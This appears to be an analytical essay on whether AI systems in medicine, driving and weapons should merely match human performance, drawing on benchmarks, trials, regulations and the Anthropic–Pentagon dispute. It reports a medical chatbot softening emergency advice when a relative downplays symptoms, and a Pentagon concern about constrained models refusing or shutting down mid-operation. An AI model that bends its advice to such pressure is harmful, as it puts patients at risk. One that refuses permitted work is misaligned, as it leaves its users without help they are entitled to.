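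These results are now mainly of historical interest. The studies most often tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, released in 2023 and 2022, and Takita and colleagues rated three quarters of them at high risk of bias. The analysis measured only average accuracy, so missing a heart attack counted the same as missing a rash.

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, partly measures bad answers as well as average ones. It has 5,000 health conversations, some with patients and some with professionals. For each conversation, doctors listed what a good reply should include or avoid and assigned points to each item. A model grades replies against the list. OpenAI's best model at the time, o3, scored 60%.

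HealthBench also has a worst-of-k score, which is the lowest score a user should expect among $k$ replies to the same conversation. If testers collect $n$ replies and rank their scores from lowest, $s_1$, to highest, $s_n$, they can estimate it as

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n-k+1}\frac{\binom{n-i}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}\,s_i .$$

Suppose a model's four replies to a question about chest pain score 0.1, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8. Their average is 0.6, which looks acceptable. The expected worst score from two randomly chosen replies is about 0.42, and the worst of all four is 0.1, perhaps because one reply left out the advice to call an ambulance. If each reply could only pass or fail, the worst-of-k score would equal pass^k.

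With 16 replies per conversation, o3's score fell from 60% to roughly 40%. So even a model with a good average sometimes gave a much poorer answer to the same question. The score doesn't reveal errors that a model makes every time, because all 16 replies would be equally bad. It is also an average over thousands of conversations, so a few dangerous ones could have little effect on it.

OpenAI also had doctors write replies. Those who worked without AI scored below the models. Doctors who could edit replies from September 2024 models improved them, but doctors given replies from April 2025 models did not. The scoring probably favours models somewhat, since long replies can collect more points and busy doctors write short ones. OpenAI didn't ask the same doctor to answer a question 16 times, so there is no human worst-of-k score for comparison.

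### A trial in Kenyan clinics

The best evidence from real care comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. In July 2025, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues of Penda and OpenAI reported on 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Some clinicians had a tool that used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to check their notes and decisions during each visit, while the others worked as usual. The tool showed a green, yellow or red signal, and a red one required the clinician to look at the possible problem it had flagged before continuing.

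Independent doctors then reviewed a random sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment than those without it. About 3.8% of their patients later said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other clinicians' patients, a difference that could be due to chance.

The trial compared clinicians who had AI with clinicians who didn't, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4o could have replaced them. The tool checked decisions that clinicians had already made, which avoids some of the deference that weakens human review of a model's drafts. The reviewers measured average error rates, and they were unlikely to see a fatal mistake that happens once in 100,000 visits because the study included fewer than 50,000 visits.

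### Chatbots and emergencies

People who ask a chatbot about their symptoms usually have no clinician checking the answer. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues, mostly at Mount Sinai in New York, tested it the following month on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that changed details such as the patient's race or a relative's opinion. Doctors had decided beforehand how urgently each patient needed care.

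ChatGPT Health rated 52% of the emergencies as less urgent than they were. It recognised typical strokes and severe allergic reactions, but it told some patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes, or whose breathing was about to fail, to see a doctor within a day or two. In borderline cases, its advice was much more likely to change when a relative played down the symptoms, usually towards less urgent care.

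This study came closer than most to measuring worst-case behaviour because it varied details that shouldn't matter and looked at the most dangerous kind of error. But 52% isn't the failure rate for real emergencies, because the researchers chose the cases and included borderline ones. They also didn't give doctors the same text under the same conditions, so the result can't show how much better a person would have done. OpenAI said the study didn't reflect typical use of the product and that the company keeps updating the model.

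How people use a chatbot can also make its results worse. In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults ten medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used GPT-4o or one of two other models from 2024, and the rest used their usual methods, such as a search engine. The models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the same models did so in less than 35% of cases, no better than those without them. Participants often left out important details or missed the right suggestion in the reply. Tests without real users would have missed this problem. Newer models ask more follow-up questions, which may help.

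### Prescriptions without a doctor

Utah has gone furthest in letting an AI system act alone. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot in which a system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. The system's operating conditions exclude controlled drugs, such as opioids and stimulants, and allow it only to renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written.

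Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before patients receive them. After that, the system can renew drugs in that class by itself, and doctors check some of its decisions later. If doctors agree with all of the first 250, the rule of three puts the disagreement rate below about 1.2% with 95% confidence. That is reasonable evidence about typical renewals, but 250 cases are far too few to rule out a dangerous error that occurs once in 10,000 renewals.

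Before the pilot, Doctronic reported that its system's treatment plans matched those of doctors in 496 of 500 urgent-care consultations (99.2%), and its first choice of diagnosis matched in 81%. These figures measure average agreement on a different task from renewing prescriptions. Deciding whether to renew a blood-pressure drug is usually easier than choosing a treatment, but in rare cases renewal could be harmful, such as when the patient has recently become pregnant.

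A doctor and a model can agree and both be wrong, for example when both miss a new drug interaction. If the reviewing doctor sees the system's recommendation first, agreement may also reflect the tendency to accept what a machine suggests. The state could test for this by planting some faulty renewals among the 250 and counting how many the doctors catch.

### Safety questions instead of medical knowledge

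UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026) describes MedGuard, a set of 1,000 questions about failures that medical exams leave out. The questions test whether a model protects private information, copes with misspelt records, corrects a user who is wrong, and treats patients equally. All 16 models that researchers tested did worse on MedGuard than on ordinary questions of medical knowledge. Telling the models to behave safely helped only a little, and not consistently.

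The models performed worst on race. The researchers changed only a patient's race or ethnicity and asked the models to predict the risk of death or the cost of care. A model got credit if its prediction stayed the same. The average score was 0.11 out of 1, and no model scored above 0.5.

This test is so strict that a model could also fail it by giving slightly different estimates for the same patient, so some of the low score may reflect inconsistency instead of bias. Both would be a problem for patients, but averaging several answers would help only with the inconsistency.

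Five medical professionals answered 200 of MedGuard's questions and did better on average than the four models chosen for comparison, especially on fairness and resisting manipulation. The study appeared in October 2026, but an early version tested 11 models on the same benchmark in November 2024, so at least some of the results may describe models about two years old. MedGuard tests robustness more than average knowledge, but its scores are averages over questions, so they don't measure the worst answer a model might give.

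### Why medicine has no equivalent of Waymo's record

| | Driving | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Waymo publishes its miles, and most competitors don't | Developers rarely publish how many medical questions a model answers, or how serious they are |
| Outcome | A crash, an injury or an airbag | A correct diagnosis or suitable advice, on which experts may disagree |
| Human benchmark | All drivers in the same area, from police reports and traffic counts | Usually a few doctors working on written cases |
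| Incident reporting | Compulsory for crashes of driverless cars | Compulsory for serious harm from medical devices, which generally excludes general-purpose chatbots |

Of the missing data, exposure would be the easiest to collect. A chatbot company could count conversations about chest pain as Waymo counts miles, though it would have to protect users' privacy. Finding out what happened to those users is harder. A car's sensors record a collision immediately, but someone whom a chatbot wrongly reassures may reach a hospital two days later and not mention the chatbot. Penda's clinics could follow up with patients because they knew who the patients were.

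Data on doctors' performance are just as incomplete. Hospitals don't routinely record how often doctors misjudge an emergency, and error rates vary widely between studies depending on what they count. For a medical benchmark as good as Waymo's, doctors and models would need to assess the same stream of ordinary patients separately, and researchers would need to check later how each patient fared.

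Compulsory reporting also reveals problems that a company's own summary might leave out. NHTSA could question the school-bus recall because it kept receiving reports of new incidents after the update. A hospital that notices a chatbot giving dangerous advice can tell the developer, but American law generally doesn't require the developer to tell anyone else.

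## Is matching human performance the right standard?

A standard based on human performance is of little use unless it specifies which people a machine has to match. British law and new UN rules compare driverless cars with careful and competent drivers, who should crash less often than average ones. A system can meet that standard and still cause rare disasters or extra harm to particular groups, so regulators need other conditions as well. Autonomous weapons are the hardest case. Nobody in the 2026 dispute over them between Anthropic and the Pentagon appears to have published an acceptable error rate for a machine or a measured error rate for soldiers.

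### Which people should a machine match?

The least demanding standard is the average person now doing the job. According to the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles, Britain's two Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, considered this standard and two stricter ones for driverless cars. The stricter standards were a competent and careful driver and a driver who does not cause accidents. Everyone who responded to the commissions wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer.

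The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires ministers to write safety principles aimed at making driverless cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and British roads safer with these cars than without them. The government published draft principles in June 2026, and both Houses of Parliament must approve them before they take effect.

A UN regulation adopted the same month also requires automated driving systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). Manufacturers will need a safety case and can't use systems that modify themselves while driving, according to the law firm Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*.

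"Careful and competent" can still mean different things. The British draft describes drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who obey traffic rules. For automated lane-keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a higher benchmark, a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner. That is close to another possible standard, matching the best people in the job.

A regulator could also ignore human performance and set a fixed target, as aviation authorities do for equipment failures. Or it could require a net benefit that leaves no group worse off. The British draft has a weaker version of the second requirement, because it only directs manufacturers to avoid a "disproportionate increase in risk to any group".

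### One machine, opposite verdicts

Suppose careful drivers account for 90% of the miles people drive and have two injury crashes per million miles. Drunk, distracted and reckless drivers account for the other 10% and have 12. The average is

$$0.9\times2+0.1\times12=3.0$$

crashes per million miles. A driverless car with 2.4 is 20% safer than the average driver and 20% more dangerous than a careful one.

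| Standard | Limit in the example (injury crashes per million miles) | Verdict on a car with 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 3.0 | Pass |
| Careful and competent driver | 2.0 | Fail |
| Best tenth of drivers | 1.0 | Fail |
| Fixed target | 0.1 | Fail |
| Net benefit, no group worse off | 3.0 overall, and no increase for any group | Fail if, say, crashes with cyclists rise from 0.2 to 0.3 |

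Whether the car would make the roads safer depends on whose driving it replaces. If it replaced a cross-section of drivers, crashes over those miles would fall by 20%. If only careful drivers switched, crashes would rise by 20%. Crashes would stay the same if reckless drivers accounted for 4% of the replaced miles, since $0.96\times2+0.04\times12=2.4$. A car that beats the average could therefore make the roads more dangerous if nearly everyone who switched to it was a careful driver, while a taxi service that mostly took people home from bars could save lives with a car that fails the careful-driver test.

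The same choice arises in medicine, where the older language models in Takita and colleagues' review matched non-specialist doctors but not specialists.

### Why Britain chose the careful driver

The government reasons that average figures for human drivers include those who are drunk, distracted or careless, so cars that match a careful driver should make the roads safer. It considered a higher standard, but found that nobody had defined one that regulators could measure. Requirements stricter than the UN's would also delay the cars, which might save lives.

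It also rejected a numerical target, such as requiring a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. British trials will be too small to give statistically significant results for some time, and police collision records are unreliable in some areas. Crash figures would also arrive too late to help a minister decide whether to authorise a new vehicle.

These are good reasons not to rely on crash counts at the start, but they leave the standard without a number. Finding one would be difficult even with better police records, because calculating careful drivers' crash rate per mile requires knowing how many miles people drive while sober and paying attention, and nobody routinely records that.

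The draft therefore describes behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The government expects vehicles that behave like careful drivers in tests to be as safe as careful drivers on the road. That inference is more reliable for learner drivers than for machines, as Waymo's trouble with school buses and closed freeway lanes showed. The Act also requires ministers to report on the vehicles' performance every year, which gives them a chance to find failures that the tests missed.

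### Does waiting for better machines cost lives?

The best-known argument for accepting a small improvement comes from *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves for the research organisation RAND. They modelled American road deaths under 500 sets of assumptions. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of these scenarios.

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
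|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety compared with human drivers at that point | 10% better | Nearly perfect |
| Years until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early introduction saved more lives in the long term under every set of assumptions, and in the short term under most of them.

The argument for matching human performance assumes that the alternative to an imperfect machine is the present human record. That record is bad, with more than 37,000 deaths on American roads in 2016, but it could be improved without replacing people. A country could require automatic emergency braking in cars that people drive, and a hospital could have a model check its doctors' decisions. Sometimes the alternative is worse than the human record, as when a patient can't reach any doctor and might benefit from a system that does worse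 than doctors.

Kalra and Groves also assume that cars improve faster when more people use them. Much of the result depends on this, because slightly safer cars save few lives by themselves. If driverless cars account for a share $s$ of miles and are safer than human drivers by a fraction $g$, then out of 37,000 annual deaths they prevent roughly

$$37{,}000\times s\times g.$$

Self-driving cars that are 10% safer than human drivers and drive 5% of the miles would prevent about 185 deaths a year, compared with about 16,650 if they were 90% safer and drove half the miles. Introducing the cars early saves more lives mainly because they are already widespread by the time they become very safe.

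Waymo's record weakens this assumption. With a fleet of a few thousand cars, it cut injury crashes by about 80% on the streets where it operates, without first selling millions of barely better cars. A large improvement in city driving evidently didn't require a wider release, though one might have brought faster progress.

The assumption is weaker still for language models. A model with fixed parameters doesn't improve through use in a hospital. Somebody has to collect its errors and train or instruct it differently. A developer can find many of the same errors by running the model alongside doctors without letting it act.

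Finally, the public has to tolerate the deaths that early machines cause. Kalra warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry, and thought the right threshold was probably between just better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse ran a driverless-car company at the time, and said that neither the spouse nor the company had influenced the report.

Human drivers continue to cause deaths while self-driving cars are delayed, and a regulator that ignores those deaths is choosing to accept them. But this supports early, limited use more clearly than it supports a low bar for general release, because a limited release provides experience while exposing few people to undiscovered faults.

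### Reasons to demand more than parity

A machine's error can repeat wherever the same model is in use. Repeated errors are worse than the same number of separate ones if they overwhelm the safeguards that normally limit the damage, such as a neighbouring hospital that could take the patients. It makes more sense to limit how many hospitals depend on one model, or to require each to keep a backup that works differently, than to set a stricter average error rate.

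New machines can also move risk from one group to another. Suppose driverless cars prevent 100 deaths a year among people in cars but cause 20 more among cyclists. Eighty fewer people die overall, but cyclists bear more risk so that others can be safer. Defenders of parity can reply that human driving already imposes risks on cyclists, and that a strict ban on harming any group would block almost every change. Such a ban would also be hard to apply. If a regulator tested ten groups whose risk hadn't changed, with a 5% false-alarm rate for each test, it would have about a 40% chance of wrongly finding that at least one group was worse off. The British wording avoids this problem, but leaves officials to decide which increases are "disproportionate".

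People may find a machine's errors harder to foresee than a human's. A pedestrian who sees a driver looking at a phone can wait on the kerb, but may get no such warning from a driverless car. Once driverless cars are on the road, their crash figures include the harm caused by surprising behaviour, so demanding a lower crash rate because of that behaviour would count the harm twice. Tests before then may not show how people react to the cars, and so may miss this harm.

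Some critics object that nobody is answerable when a machine kills someone. A better error rate doesn't solve that problem, but a law can by making someone responsible. Under the British scheme, a regulated organisation must ensure that an authorised vehicle continues to meet the test. A hospital that uses a general-purpose language model would need a law or contract that assigns similar responsibility. Even then, a company can pay compensation but can't go to prison, which may matter to victims' families and give the company less reason to take care.

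The best reason to reject simple parity is that an average can hide a small number of terrible errors. Suppose that in 100,000 cases doctors make 1,000 minor errors and 10 fatal ones, while a model makes 400 minor errors and 20 fatal ones. The model makes 58% fewer errors, but its errors kill twice as many patients. The right reply is to require parity at each level of severity, but that is much harder to prove. By the rule of three, it would take about 30,000 cases without a fatal error to show that the model's fatal error rate is no higher than the doctors' rate of one in 10,000.

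Most of these objections are therefore reasons to add conditions rather than to raise the required average. A regulator could require an AI system to match a careful professional overall and also to stay within separate limits on severe errors and on harm to particular groups.

### How much safer do people want machines to be?

The public seems to want more than parity with human performance. In a 2019 survey of about 500 people in China, Liu, Yang and Xu found that respondents would tolerate driverless cars only if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers. The survey concerned deaths, and Waymo has had too few of those for a firm comparison. Its rate of injury crashes is less than a fifth of its human benchmark, which would meet the respondents' standard if it applied to injuries.

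In 2021, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan reported three American experiments with 4,566 participants. Many participants wouldn't adopt a driverless car unless it was far safer than the average driver, partly because they thought they drove better than average. Such people won't be impressed by a car that is only 10% safer than the average driver.

British opinion looks less demanding. When an earlier government proposed the careful-driver standard, 56% of respondents to its consultation supported it and 39% opposed it, though the respondents weren't a random sample. In six workshops that the government commissioned later, people accepted the standard more readily when they understood that it was higher than average. The UK government's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes that British law already uses the standard to judge human drivers.

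People can also lose confidence in a machine quickly. In a 2015 study, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to predict business students' performance from their application data. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or a statistical model's. In one experiment, about two thirds of those who had not seen the model's results chose the model, compared with about a quarter of those who had. The model was more accurate than the participants, so seeing its mistakes led many to make the worse choice.

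Later studies found limits to this "algorithm aversion". In 2018, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its predictions, even slightly. Logg, Minson and Moore reported in 2019 that people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Their participants generally hadn't seen the algorithm fail, so people may start with high expectations of machines and react strongly when one fails. In a 2020 study by Awad and colleagues, however, participants blamed the driver more than the automated car in hypothetical crashes where the two shared control and both made mistakes.

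Abandoning a machine after one error can be rational. A tired pharmacist's slip may never happen again, but a model that misreads a label may misread it every time. A bizarre answer from a language model may reveal a hidden fault, unlike the model's errors in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiment, which were ordinary forecasting misses.

These studies help a regulator predict whether people will use a machine and how they might react to an accident. They are a poor basis for choosing the safety standard, because some of the demand for extra safety comes from people overrating their own driving. A regulator that expects a backlash could publish clear comparisons and investigate every serious failure. Fewer people would die that way than if the regulator withheld a machine that is clearly safer.

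### The dispute over autonomous weapons

On 26 February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why the company would not allow its models to power fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. He wrote that these weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" for them (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*).

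The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that the company was trying to seize a veto over military operations. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February but said that other suppliers had never raised them. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports that the Pentagon also said it didn't want AI weapons that operate without human involvement. The immediate disagreement was therefore more about who decides when a model is reliable enough than about a particular weapon. In April, the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) noted that the Pentagon was not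 publicly known to be using any leading AI model inside an autonomous weapon.

On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon made that designation under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the two designations as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. The government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) reports that the majority found that designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation.

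On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) predicts in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court will agree to rehear it.

The Pentagon also made a reliability argument, and the appeals court accepted its concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation. Anthropic worried about a weapon that attacks the wrong target, while the Pentagon worried about a system that fails to act when soldiers need it. A safety standard for weapons would have to limit each kind of failure separately. However, Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed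 it, and that the company's restrictions were purely contractual. A model might still refuse a request because of its training, but the Pentagon can test for that before deployment.

### What the Pentagon's own rules require

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it last updated in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can satisfy this rule by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then chooses its own targets. The Congressional Research Service explains that a person does not have to approve each attack.

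The directive also requires realistic testing, including against opponents who adapt, and new tests after significant changes to a system. Senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before use. One of the directive's stated aims, quoted by the advocacy group Public Citizen, is to minimise "the probability and consequences of failures", but the directive does not specify how low that probability must be.

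A US Senate committee has approved text that would put similar requirements into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon's testing office would have to ensure that weapons are "sufficiently robust to minimize failures". The text would also create a database of failures and near misses, which could eventually supply the missing error rates. But a separate proposal would cut the testing office's budget by two thirds.

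Testing a weapon is harder than testing a taxi because an enemy chooses many of the situations the weapon will face. Even if a weapon identifies tanks correctly 3,000 times in a row, an enemy who discovers that a painted tarpaulin confuses it can make that rare failure common within a day.

### Cummings's case for a ban

Mary "Missy" Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and former Navy fighter pilot, proposes a test other than human parity. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025), she argues that governments should ban generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, from controlling or guiding any weapon until someone can model and predict its hallucinations. Her premises are that generative AI is inherently unreliable and that unreliable technology doesn't belong where errors can kill.

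Supporters of military AI could object that nobody can predict exactly when a soldier will make a mistake either. Armies manage human error with training, rules and discipline, and a weapon could also have safeguards, such as conventional software that blocks attacks outside a set area. Cummings's second premise also seems too broad, because applied literally it would rule out tools like the language model that helped clinicians in Nairobi make fewer errors.

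The argument is more persuasive for weapons than for medicine, because a weapon's error may be irreversible within seconds and the person it harms has no chance to question it. Cummings's condition might be achievable for a narrowly defined task if predicting failures means estimating how often they will happen, which researchers can already do for some rare failures. They are much worse at identifying which cases will go wrong, and requiring that would be a far stricter standard than anyone applies to people.

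In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, Cummings calls for physical test ranges for military AI, warning that relying only on simulation could lead to "catastrophic oversights".

### Has anyone stated a threshold?

Amodei's statement gives no error rate at which a model would be reliable enough. It mentions a human benchmark, the "critical judgment" of professional troops, but doesn't say how often that judgment fails. Hegseth's standard of lawful use doesn't include an error rate either. The laws of war require soldiers to distinguish combatants from civilians and to take precautions, but set no maximum rate of mistaken identity. Judge Lin's order says that evaluators compare a model's responses with human ones before the military deploys the model, but its account of those tests mentions no pass mark.

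Craig Martell, formerly the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, came closest to setting a threshold. According to Public Citizen, he said that a chatbot advising soldiers on how to use a new battlefield technology had better be right 99.999% of the time. That allows one error in 100,000 answers, and showing it with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 correct answers in a row. It would be odd to accept a lower standard for a machine that decides whom to kill than for one that provides information.

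Setting a human benchmark for weapons would require data that armies rarely publish. A fair comparison with a machine needs the number of wrongful attacks, including those on civilians, divided by the number of decisions to fire or hold fire under similar conditions. Friendly fire caused 35 of the 148 American battle deaths in the 1991 Gulf War, but that share of deaths doesn't show how often soldiers' decisions led to wrongful attacks.

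Keeping a person in charge of each attack does not always prevent fatal mistakes. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile system mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile. Its crew, with very little time to decide, fired and killed both airmen. The law can hold a human operator responsible for such a decision. *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), a summary of a proposed American law from Senator Slotkin's office, gives human accountability as the reason for restricting lethal weapons that act without human involvement. Accountability is a serious reason to restrict these weapons even if machines turn out to make fewer mistakes, but a commander can't use it to predict how many mistakes people or machines will make.
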